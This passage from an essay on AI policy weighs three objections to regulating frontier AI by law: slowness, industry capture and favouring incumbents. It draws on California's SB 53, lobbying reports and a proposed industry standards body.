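One objection to relying on law is that it moves too slowly for AI. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of this, because it showed that SB 53 was already out of date in its first year. Congress is even slower. It has not passed a comprehensive AI bill, even with support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

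*Trust but Verify* treats the timing of regulation as a dilemma, since a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves the technical rules to companies, which can revise them quickly, and collects evidence for later laws. That partly answers the objection to acting early, though the evidence will be limited if companies don't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. States can also move faster than Congress. By the start of October, Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But in 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

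A law is sometimes harder to carry out than to pass. In its proposal for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI accepts that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the proposal relies on tests, measures and certified assessors that do not exist yet. Illinois's audits may face the same difficulty. Waiting to legislate would not create the assessors, though, and firms are more likely to train them if a law guarantees customers.

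The second objection is that the companies will write the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, and the smaller fine and narrower whistleblower protection are consistent with that. Experts also move between the two sides. After finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one co-author joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but people who may want a job at an AI company have a reason not to offend it.

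This is a stronger argument for designing laws carefully than for self-regulation, under which a company writes all its own rules without having to persuade a legislature. Still, a captured law can be worse than none if it prevents better ones. SB 53 stops Californian cities and counties from setting their own rules on catastrophic risks, and a weak federal law could do the same to the states.

The third objection is that regulation favours incumbents, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford compliance lawyers that a new one cannot. SB 53 deals with this fairly well. A start-up with revenue of $20 million has no duties under it unless it trains a model above the computing threshold, and even then it avoids the most expensive duties. The FINRA-style body is more worrying. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella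 among those who praised it. Their support is unlikely to reassure people who suspect a cartel, as Aidan Gomez does. If the largest developers paid for the body and designed its tests, they could demand evidence that only they could afford to produce. Charging fees in proportion to revenue and barring members' staff from judging competitors' models would each reduce the problem.
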